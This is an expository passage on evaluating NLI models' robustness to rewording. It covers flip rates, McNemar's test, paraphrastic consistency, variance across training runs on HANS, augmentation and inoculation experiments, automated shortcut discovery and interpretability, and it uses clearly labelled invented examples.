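The any-of-k formula follows the wording of Arakelyan and colleagues, who check whether "at least one of the candidates" changes the label. Their printed equation reverses the inequality, so taken literally it counts the items on which at least one rewrite leaves the answer *unchanged*. Their N includes only the items the model originally got right.

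### Small accuracy changes can hide many flips

Here are invented results for 1,000 pairs with two labels, entailment and non-entailment:

| | Rewrite right | Rewrite wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 750 | 50 |
| Original wrong | 40 | 160 |

Accuracy falls only one point, from 80% to 79%, because the 40 newly correct answers nearly cancel the 50 newly wrong ones. But the model changes its answer on 90 pairs, a flip rate of 9%. If the tester counted only pairs the model originally got right, the flip rate would be 50/800, or 6.3%. Family consistency is 75%.

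To check whether the one-point fall could be chance, the tester can use McNemar's test. It ignores the pairs on which both answers were right or both were wrong, since these can't affect the difference in accuracy. If b answers went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives it, is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

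For a 50 to 40 split, the test statistic is (10 − 1)²/90 = 0.9, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. If rewording were as likely to help as to hurt, 90 changes would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time. A 55 to 35 split would have just reached significance.

The result concerns only the direction of the changes, so the 90 flips are still real. A fine-tuned classifier normally gives the same answer to the same input, so if the wording made no difference to it, there would be no flips. The exact rate is uncertain because of sampling error, but for 90 flips in 1,000 pairs the 95% interval is about 7.4% to 10.9%, well above zero. RoBERTa's results on PaRTE are a real example. They imply 52 losses and 38 gains, which isn't a significant fall in accuracy either.

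A few changes can be statistically significant if nearly all of them go the same way. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, in which one method fixes eight of another's errors and introduces one new error. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain why the comparison has to be item by item. They wanted to know whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had damaged it, but the statistics are the same for rewrites. Both accuracies come from the same items, so they rise and fall together, and treating them as independent overstates the uncertainty. If there is no true difference in accuracy, the standard error of the change is

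√(flip rate / N)

In the invented example, this is 0.95 points, compared with 1.8 points if the tester wrongly treats the two scores as independent. Under the formula, testing a model that often flips also requires more pairs. At the same rates, the one-point fall would need about 3,700 pairs to be significant.

### How the rates grow with more rewrites

An any-of-k rate rises with k because each rewrite gives the model another chance to change its answer. If each rewrite independently flips 2.7% of answers, 0.973⁵ = 87.2% of items keep the same answer through five rewrites, and the any-of-five rate is 12.8%. Family consistency falls as the number of versions grows, for the same reason. A model that gets each of five versions right 97% of the time, independently, gets all five right on only 0.97⁵ = 86% of items.

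| | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of-k flip rate, by number of rewrites | 2.7% | 5.3% | 12.8% | 23.9% | 42.2% |
| Family consistency, by number of versions | 97.0% | 94.1% | 85.9% | 73.7% | 54.4% |

Errors are rarely independent, though. If each rewrite flips 2.7% of items, the share flipped by at least one of five rewrites can range from 2.7%, when the same items flip every time, to 13.5%, when no item flips twice. The average of 12.9% that Arakelyan and colleagues found on MultiNLI is therefore compatible with an average flip rate of 2.6% to 12.9% per rewrite. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by also reporting the average flip rate of the individual rewrites.

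More realistically, the model's decisions are close on some items and safe on the rest. Suppose 10% of items flip on 27% of rewrites and the others never flip. The average flip rate is still 2.7%, but 7.9% of items flip on at least one of five rewrites. That share can never exceed 10%, however many rewrites the tester adds. A rate that levels off like this suggests that the instability is confined to certain items.

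Some evidence for this pattern comes from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which examines how answers to multiple-choice questions change when the options are reordered. These flips were concentrated on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities, even among questions it got wrong in every order. Flip rates also fell sharply as accuracy rose across the models and tests.

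Family consistency likewise drops less when errors fall on the same items. A model with 97% accuracy on each of five versions can have a family consistency anywhere from 85% to 97%. A figure far below that range is a sign that some versions are harder than others. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.9% on the original CRTBench questions. If the rewrites were equally easy for it, its family consistency would be at least 94.5%, but it was 60.3%.

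### Random variation

Prompted language models can give different answers to the same input. Kübler and colleagues point out that this happens even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding errors can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling.

The total score can hide this variation too. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one group on the first run and 8 on a repeat, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18. On the other 58 items in the repeat, only one verdict changed. Random variation can differ greatly between groups of items, so testers should measure it on the items they are using.

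The correction is to run both the original and the rewrite twice. Suppose there are two labels, and the model gets an item right with probability p in the original wording and q in the new one. If the runs are independent:

- The flip rate between the two wordings is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).
- The flip rate from repeating the original is 2p(1 − p).
- The flip rate from repeating the rewrite is 2q(1 − q).

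Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from the rate between wordings leaves an excess of (p − q)², where p and q are the chances of a right answer on the original and the rewrite. The excess is zero if the wording makes no difference. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the model flips 42% of the time between wordings and an average of 33% of the time on repeats, so the excess is nine points. The rewrite lowered the chance of a right answer by 30 points in this example, so a small excess can reflect a large effect, and it should not be read as the share of items affected. Repeating only the original would overstate the excess at 24 points.

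Another check is whether a change to the input affects the same items each time. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures how irrelevant context changes a model's performance on each question, randomly splits the measurements in half, and correlates the changes in the two halves. Pure noise would give a correlation near zero. Across eight models and four question sets, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. GPT-5.5's was 0.62 on MMLU-Pro but 0.35 on HLE, a harder set. The added context therefore had some repeatable effect in every case, but for several models much of the change on any single question was noise.

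### Faulty rewrites and constant answers

A tester also needs to estimate how many rewrites changed the correct label. Checking only the flips, as the LGMT audit did, misses items where the correct label changed but the model kept its old answer. Having people read a random sample of both the flips and the unchanged answers gives a better estimate.

In the invented example, suppose the samples suggest the correct label changed in 20% of the 90 flips and 1% of the 910 unchanged answers. That makes 18 false flips and about 9 faulty pairs that didn't flip. Removing them leaves 72 flips in 973 pairs, or 7.4% instead of 9%. The effect on accuracy may be larger. If the model's answer matched the changed label in all 18 false flips, only 32 losses would be real, against 40 gains, and the apparent fall in accuracy would become a rise.

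Small samples make this correction very uncertain. Annotators accepted 99% of the 100 rewordings they checked from Arakelyan and colleagues, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true fault rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5.4%. The upper figure is twice 2.7%, the per-rewrite flip rate that would produce their MultiNLI result if the flips were independent.

Flip rates need to be reported with accuracy by gold label, because a model that always gives the same answer never flips. Family consistency isn't enough either. If half the items are entailments, a model that always answers "entailment" has a family consistency of 50% however many rewrites there are, while a model that independently gets each of five versions right 80% of the time has only 33%. Accuracy by gold label makes the constant answer obvious, because it is 100% on entailments and 0% on the rest.

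Separating the labels can also reveal a shift that McNemar's test misses. Suppose all 50 losses in the example were entailments and all 40 gains were non-entailments. Then all 90 changes were from "entailment" to "not entailment", as expected from a model that follows the overlap rule when a rewording removes shared words. Overall accuracy would barely change, because the 40 gains offset most of the 50 losses.

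### How many errors are due to wording?

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, developed a measure that combines many phrasings of the same problem. They call it paraphrastic consistency, or P_C. It is the probability that a model gets two phrasings of a problem either both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's phrasings that the model gets right and E is the average over problems, then

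P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

A model with 80% accuracy could get 80% of problems right in every phrasing and the rest wrong in every phrasing. Its P_C would then be 100%, and none of its errors would depend on wording. If it instead got 80% of the phrasings of each problem right, its P_C would be 68%, the minimum for that accuracy, and rephrasing the problem could fix any of its errors.

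Between these extremes, E[θ(1 − θ)] measures how much a model's correctness varies across phrasings of the same problem. Dividing it by A(1 − A), where A is overall accuracy, gives the share of the total variation that comes from wording. Dividing it by the error rate, 1 − A, gives the chance that a randomly chosen error would disappear with another phrasing.

The ParaNLU dataset has 1,000 problems and 7,782 paraphrases written by people. In the abductive problems, a quarter of the total, the model must choose which of two hypotheses better explains two observations. In the rest, called defeasible problems, it must determine whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a woman is bowling, learning that her ball fell in the gutter makes a strike less likely. An author checked every paraphrase. Paraphrases did not have to be exactly equivalent to the originals,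 so "The man saved 10% with a coupon" could replace "The man got a discount" if it affected the hypothesis in the same way.

The table shows results for the defeasible problems based on SNLI. Srikanth and colleagues had deliberately chosen problems of varied difficulty, so they reweighted these scores to match the ordinary test set. The two right-hand columns come from applying the formulas above to their figures.

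| Model | Accuracy | P_C | Variation due to wording | Errors another phrasing would fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6% | 80.9% | 38% | 20% |
| BiLSTM | 60.4% | 74.2% | 54% | 33% |
| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% | 32% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 80.5% | 84.1% | 51% | 41% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3% | 88.0% | 24% | 12% |

About a third of RoBERTa's errors therefore depended on the phrasing, and the figure was similar (29–37%) on the other three groups of problems. These are probably slight underestimates because the formula for P_C also compares each phrasing with itself, which hides roughly an eighth of the disagreement when a problem has about eight phrasings. Correcting for this would lower RoBERTa's P_C to about 88.7% and raise the share of its errors that depended on the phrasing to 37%.

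P_C has to be read alongside accuracy because a model can be consistent without doing the task well. GPT-3 Curie was almost as consistent as RoBERTa but scored no better than guessing. On the abductive problems, the bag-of-words model and the BiLSTM had a P_C of 100% and accuracy of about 52%. RoBERTa was also highly consistent after training on 5% of the data or less, because it gave every problem the same answer, and its consistency fell as it learned the task.

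Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the model was inconsistent because rewording removed annotation artifacts. They trained a second RoBERTa on the new sentence alone, and treated a problem as likely to contain an artifact if this model got it right. In one group of defeasible problems, the full model's P_C was 91.4% on problems likely to contain an artifact and 84.0% on the rest. In the other two groups, the gap was under three points. The full model was therefore inconsistent even on problems that probably had no artifact to remove.

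RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones in three of the four groups. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in wording and structure, so tests that use only machine paraphrases may make models look more stable than they are.

### Training the same model again

Everything so far concerns one trained model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times and tested each version on HANS. All 100 started from the same pre-trained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final classification layer.

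| Items | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS non-entailments: lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject-object swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS non-entailments: subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS non-entailments: constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The first HANS study tested a single trained BERT model, which got every subject-object swap wrong. Another training run could have scored 66% on these swaps, and the researchers might then have concluded that BERT had partly learned who did what to whom. The result for passives is much more reliable, because no run scored above 4%. MultiNLI accuracy did not indicate which findings would hold up when training was repeated.

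Later work cited in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) found that the 100 models fall into two groups, one that does relatively well on the lexical overlap items and one that largely ignores word order. The groups occupy separate low-error regions in the space of possible weights. This suggests that training can lead to either of two solutions that do equally well on MultiNLI.

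Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, investigated why scores on stress tests vary so much. If Cᵢ is 1 when a training run gets item i right and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of accuracy between runs is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

where the second sum covers every pair of different items. The variance term reflects instability on individual items, and the covariance term reflects items that go right or wrong together. These are the results for BERT over ten runs, as standard deviations in percentage points:

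| Test | Actual | If items varied independently |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| Word overlap (Naik and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Numbers (Naik and colleagues) | 3.76 | 0.33 |

Individual answers were at least as stable on HANS as on MultiNLI, but HANS scores varied more because answers to items from the same template tend to change together. The figures imply that the 30,000 HANS items give about as stable a score as 130 unrelated items would.

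McNemar's significance test also assumes that the items are independent, so it can give a misleadingly small p-value if many items share a template, or if a tester makes five rewrites of each original and counts them as five separate items. Comparing averages across templates or families is safer, as is repeating the training if the claim is about a type of model. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both variance terms over several runs. Someone testing a commercial language model can't retrain it, so the results apply only to that release.

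### Do rewordings change the rankings?

A benchmark can give the wrong absolute scores and still put models in the right order. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues tested this in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). They ran 34 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, none of which is an NLI dataset. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options stayed the same.

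On average, models gave more than one answer across the six versions for 15–30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy was mostly lower on the paraphrased questions. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher on the originals, five scored about the same and one scored lower. A model counted as scoring about the same if its original score lay within the middle half of 1,000 scores, each from a random mix of versions. With thousands of questions, that range is probably only a few tenths of a point wide, so the count is weak evidence of how far scores fell.

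The paraphrases also need more checking, as Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of different answers to a question, and faulty paraphrases would raise it too, yet the researchers take its rise with each added paraphrase as a good sign.

Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). For smaller models, the correlation was negative (−0.51), probably partly because some models gave the same answer every time. Four of the weakest models, from three different developers, had the same scores as each other on all six benchmarks, averaging 24%, as we would expect if they always chose the same option number.

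Paraphrasing changed the rankings little, and Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark. However, the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were too far apart for rewording to change their order. The 34 models form 561 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 still allows about 28 of them to reverse order. A ranking based on a single wording is much less reliable for two models a point or two apart.

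## Finding out why a model failed

Suppose a classifier answers "entailment" for the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" and the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers". There are at least five possible explanations:

- The model follows the overlap rule.
- It follows another shortcut, such as answering "entailment" for any two short, simple sentences.
- Its training data had too few passive sentences for it to learn what they imply.
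- It can't represent who helped whom in a passive sentence.
- The item is faulty, and the model's answer is defensible.

| To choose between | Look at |
|---|---|
| A faulty item and a fault in the model | Labels from people who don't know the expected answer. If they agree with the model, the item is faulty. |
| The overlap rule and another shortcut | Items on which the two rules give different answers, such as short, simple pairs that share few words. |
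| A shortcut and too few passives in training | Other constructions on which the shortcut fails. A shortcut causes errors there too, while a lack of passives affects only passives. |
| A shortcut and an inability to represent the roles | Another task that depends on the roles. A model that can't represent them should fail that task as well. |
| Too few passives and an inability to represent the roles | The effect of training on more passives, which helps only if the model can represent the roles. |

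Some of these explanations can be true together. For example, a model may follow the overlap rule because its training data had few counterexamples.

For the last comparison, the tester adds examples of the failed construction to the training data, retrains the model and tests it on new items. If accuracy rises, this kind of model can learn to pass such items but didn't learn to from the original data. If accuracy doesn't rise, the model may be unable to learn the distinction, or it may have needed more examples or different ones.

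### Retraining on items like those in HANS

McCoy and colleagues retrained the four classifiers that had failed HANS. They added 30,000 items to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size, using the same 30 sentence types as HANS but none of its test items. The table shows the retrained models' accuracy on the non-entailments, where the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MultiNLI before | MultiNLI after |
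|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 26% | 74% | 100% | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| ESIM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| SPINN | 90% | 100% | 100% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.1% | 84.4% |

Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "The senators helped the managers" from "The managers helped the senators", whatever data it is trained on. Its 26% probably comes from constructions it can identify from their words alone. For example, when the subject and object swap places, the hypothesis has exactly the same words as the premise. No entailment in HANS has this property, so a model could learn to reject every such pair without using word order.

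BERT could have passed the swaps in the same way. To find out whether the models had only memorised the sentence types, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six of the 30 types out of the added data and tested the models on those six. These are some of BERT's results:

| Type left out | Non-entailments, before | Non-entailments, after | Entailments, before | Entailments, after |
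|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases ("The judge behind the manager …") | 25% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clauses ("… the banker who the tourists saw") | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| Adverbs ("probably" and "certainly") | 8% | 84% | 100% | 96% |
| Clauses after verbs ("said that" and "remembered that") | 22% | 98% | 99% | 43% |
| Clauses after "if" and "because" | 49% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
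| Passives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

For prepositional phrases, relative clauses and adverbs, BERT learned to reject the false hypotheses and still accepted nearly all the true ones, even though the added training examples included none of these types. This is good evidence that it learned more than the templates. For clauses after "if" and "because", the 100% score is misleading, since BERT rejected almost every hypothesis. Before retraining, it had at least treated the two kinds of clause differently.

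The passive results come from two separate experiments. When the added data contained only passives that entailed their hypotheses, BERT labelled every passive that didn't as entailment. When it contained only passives that didn't entail their hypotheses, BERT labelled every passive that did as non-entailment, although it had labelled all of these correctly before. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment, which would mean that the retraining had replaced one shortcut with another.

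They also tested the fully retrained BERT on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparisons. Accuracy on the non-entailments rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. BERT still got all the entailments right, even though their hypotheses repeat the premise word for word, so it had not simply learned to reject any hypothesis with the same words as the premise.

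### Smaller doses

The inoculation experiments of Liu and colleagues, also from 2019, used much less new data. A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training set. Liu and colleagues distinguished three outcomes, each of which has another possible explanation:

| Stress test accuracy | Benchmark accuracy | Liu and colleagues' interpretation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Unchanged | The original data lacked variety. | The model has learned to recognise the test items. |
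| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model has a basic weakness. | The model needed more examples. |
| Any change | Falls | The two datasets conflict. | The model has forgotten part of its earlier training. |

The second outcome reveals little about why a model failed. For example, ESIM didn't recover on misspelled words, and neither did a version that Liu and colleagues trained to read individual letters. ESIM's use of whole-word representations therefore doesn't fully explain the weakness, and the experiment doesn't identify what does.

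Decomposable Attention recovered on the numbers test but got worse at MultiNLI, as ESIM had. About 35% of the hypotheses in that test contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those pairs are neutral, a pattern that a model can learn without doing arithmetic. The method is also uninformative when nearly all the items have the same label, as in the antonym set, where training would only teach a model to answer "contradiction".

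### Swapping subjects and objects

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tests two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. The "missed connection" hypothesis is that pre-training already gives BERT information about subjects and objects, but MultiNLI has few examples showing that they matter for inference. The "representational inadequacy" hypothesis is that BERT lacks some of the necessary information about sentence structure. The first hypothesis predicts that a few examples of one construction will improve BERT's performance on others, while the second predicts that BERT will need many examples of each construction.

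They added between 101 and 1,215 examples made from MultiNLI's own sentences. The most effective kind used a sentence as the premise and swapped its subject and object to make the hypothesis. For instance, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" doesn't entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Some labels were wrong, because swapping the subject and object doesn't always change the meaning. If a buyer met a seller, the seller also met the buyer.

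With 405 of these examples, BERT got every subject-object swap in HANS right. With 1,215, accuracy on all the non-entailments in the lexical overlap group rose from 28% to 73%, and accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. BERT also improved on constructions that weren't in the added data, from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases and from 2% to 50% on sentences such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned". Adding scrambled sentences with random labels didn't help.

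Every added swap was a non-entailment, so BERT may have improved partly by becoming more reluctant to accept hypotheses with high overlap. It did reject more true entailments than before, but this reluctance can't explain the whole improvement. Before the swaps were added, BERT accepted 72% of the false hypotheses, so its acceptance rate for true ones could have been at most 28 points higher. Afterwards, its accuracy was similar on both kinds. If that accuracy was about 73%, BERT accepted about 73% of true hypotheses and 27% of false ones, a gap of 46 points.

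These results favour the missed-connection explanation, with passives as the main exception. Adding 1,215 swaps raised accuracy on the non-entailed passives to only 13%, and adding 1,215 passives instead left it at 1%. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pre-training may not give it good representations of passives. But in the 2019 experiment, BERT got all the HANS passives right after training on the full set of added items, about 1,000 per sentence type. It can evidently learn the distinction for sentences built on that template, even if a smaller, more varied set of passives isn't enough.

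Both the 2019 and 2020 studies used small classifiers, and later results complicate the view that the training data caused the failures. *UNMASK* trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same MultiNLI data. On the non-entailments in the lexical overlap group, BERT averaged 9.5% accuracy and RoBERTa 80.5%. MultiNLI's few counterexamples were therefore enough for a model with better pre-training to reject most of these hypotheses. However, RoBERTa still scored only 30.2% on the subsequence group and 40.7% on the constituent group.

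### Making the shortcut worse on purpose

If a lack of counterexamples causes the shortcut, removing the remaining ones should strengthen it. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, did this with a classifier built from the language model Llama-2-7B. They trained it further on a set in which every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did. Its accuracy on the non-entailments in HANS's lexical overlap group then fell towards zero.

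This set was mainly a check that their test could detect harm. They also wanted to know whether ordinary synthetic data, written by a language model, would reinforce the shortcut. They had another copy of Llama-2-7B, trained on MultiNLI, write about 1.8 million pairs, and used up to 73,080 of them. They expected accuracy to rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS. This happened clearly for only one of six starting models, the one first trained on 20,000 MultiNLI examples. Still, further training on original pairs usually led to higher accuracy on HANS than further training on synthetic pairs.

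Their counts suggest why the effect was weak:

| | Original | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with full overlap, per 1,000 | 6.1 | 14.6 |
| Share of those that are entailments | 90% | 92% |
| Counterexamples to the overlap rule, per 1,000 pairs | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The synthetic pairs had full overlap more than twice as often, but the overlap rule was only slightly more accurate on them. Counterexamples were also twice as common, which may have offset some of the damage. Synthetic data with fewer counterexamples might give a different result.

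### Giving the model the sentence structure

If a model fails because it can't work out who did what to whom, providing that information should help. Min and colleagues (2025) added an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) of each sentence. An AMR is a graph that links an action to its participants and labels their roles, largely regardless of how the sentence is worded.

The graphs didn't help BERT. It scored 52% on HANS when trained on text alone, 47% with the graphs written out as text, 49% with them encoded as graphs, and 51% with only the graphs. With only the graphs, BERT labeled 98.3% of the items "entailment", even more than with plain sentences.

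This seems to count against the idea that BERT merely lacked the structure, but other explanations are possible. A program produced the graphs and may have made mistakes, and BERT had to learn to read them during training. The overlap shortcut also works on graphs, because two graphs with the actor and judge in opposite roles still contain the same concepts. The training data therefore gave BERT as little reason to use the roles in a graph as the roles in a sentence.

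Adding the graphs to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on HANS from 82% to 87% but lowered it on MultiNLI from 91% to 75%. Min and colleagues conclude that the graphs exaggerate small differences between sentences and so push the model towards "No". That could explain the drop on MultiNLI, but accuracy on HANS rose. Perhaps the graphs draw attention to every difference, which would help when a small difference determines the label and hurt otherwise.

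### Finding shortcuts automatically

In all of these studies, researchers had to suspect a shortcut before they could test for it. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, automates the search:

1. GPT-4o reads MultiNLI pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that can check any pair.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
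3. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and another language model checks the label.
4. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the edits significantly lower the probability it gives to the associated label, by more than three points on average.

From 5,000 pairs, the first step produced 625 candidates. Among the patterns that passed the statistical tests, the ten with the highest scores went on to the editing step. They included word overlap and negation, which researchers had already found by hand. According to the edits, BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa six. Here are five of the results for BERT:

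| Pattern | Predicts | Edited pairs | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 106 | −15.0 points |
| More than half the words shared | entailment | 188 | −13.2 points |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 93 | −11.1 points |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 421 | −7.9 points |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 27 | −7.4 points |

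The drop was almost as large for the last pattern, which BERT supposedly doesn't use, as for negation. The paper cites this pattern as evidence that a strong pattern in the data doesn't have to affect the model, but 27 pairs are too few to settle whether BERT uses it.

Faulty edits may also have inflated the effects. A human reviewer found that 5 of 50 edited NLI pairs no longer clearly had their original label, though all five were borderline. If one edit in ten really changed the label and the model detected every change, the average probability could fall by up to ten points without any shortcut. However, for three of the contradiction patterns, the same edits hardly affected RoBERTa, which should detect a changed label at least as well as BERT. The effect on BERT for those three is therefore probably due to the pattern.

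*UNMASK* then used the patterns to retrain BERT. In one method, a small helper model learned to predict labels from the patterns alone, and BERT's training gave less weight to examples the helper got right. This raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailments in the lexical overlap group from 9.5% to 54.3%, and lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI by less than a point. But the 54.3% is an average of three training runs that varied widely, scoring 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%. Simpler ways of finding patterns led to about 40%, each in a single run. One of *UNMASK*'s three runs scored below that, so it isn't clear how much its more elaborate search adds.

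Another method retrained BERT on groups of examples balanced so that the patterns no longer predicted the label. It reduced the effect of the edits by about 62%, compared with 52% for the helper method, but raised accuracy on the same HANS items to only 27.2%. A model can therefore depend less on the listed patterns and still make the errors that the overlap rule is supposed to explain. Reduced reliance on overlap doesn't show whether the model now uses word order.

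The search can also find only patterns that a short program can check. It would miss a shortcut based on topic or writing style.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's answers by examining its internal calculations. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that such explanations could become a way to evaluate models, and use NLI as a case study. Researchers found the NLI shortcuts through years of trial and error. With a reliable method for examining a trained model, they could in principle find a shortcut without building a test set for it, measure how often the model uses it, and remove it.

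This is a proposal, and interpretability methods cannot yet do it for NLI. Lee and colleagues set three conditions for an explanation. It must be falsifiable by experiment. It must be reproducible, with the same mechanism appearing across runs and on different kinds of input. It must also predict failures that nobody has yet observed.

Current methods often don't fully explain why a model failed. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal activity into separate features, each ideally standing for one concept. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see whether the model's answers change. Lee and colleagues report that the same intervention can work on one input and fail on another, that it often affects several behaviours at once, and that several features can appear to cause the same behaviour. In one case, a feature for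 refusing requests, identified from chat conversations, didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

Their example of a translation model shows why it is hard to say what a feature means. If all the doctors in the training data are men, a neuron that responds to doctors may represent either the profession or the gender. Similarly, a BERT neuron that responds to MultiNLI pairs with full overlap could be detecting either overlap or entailment, since about 90% of those pairs are entailments. To find out which, a researcher needs pairs with full overlap and no entailment, such as those in HANS. So researchers who look inside the model still need stress tests, at least for this shortcut.

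Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. McCoy and colleagues point out that the same version of BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some knowledge of which noun is the subject. Yet after training on MultiNLI, it got every subject-object swap wrong. Evidence that BERT represents the subject would count against the idea that it can't distinguish a sentence from its swapped version, but nobody could have predicted this failure from that evidence. A more convincing experiment would change the part of the model that supposedly represents the subject, then check whether the model's answers to the swaps change as predicted while its answers to other items stay the same.

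### Has a retrained model learned the task or the test?

A retrained model that passes HANS may have learned to use sentence structure, or it may have learned which HANS sentence types go with which label. Testing it on the same sentence types with different nouns and verbs can't distinguish the two. The tester needs constructions that were absent from the added training data. The tester also needs to score both labels, because otherwise a model that just answers "entailment" less often will seem to have improved.

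By that standard, BERT learned part of the task. After training on other constructions, it could distinguish true from false hypotheses for prepositional phrases and relative clauses, which memorised templates don't explain. But when the added data contained only non-entailed passives, it got all the entailed ones wrong. A model that had learned to work out who did what to whom wouldn't have done that, and it would have improved more on the long comparisons. BERT seems to have learned several narrower rules, some of which happen to work on new constructions.

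A useful further test would keep the training data the same size but vary how many constructions it covers. If a model trained on 20 constructions handles new ones much better than a model trained on five, the first model is probably learning something general. If both do well only on constructions close to those they have seen, more training items will mostly improve the test score rather than the model's general ability.

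Testers can't choose what to leave out of a hosted language model's training data, which may already include the public HANS items. They therefore have to write new constructions to use in place of withheld ones.
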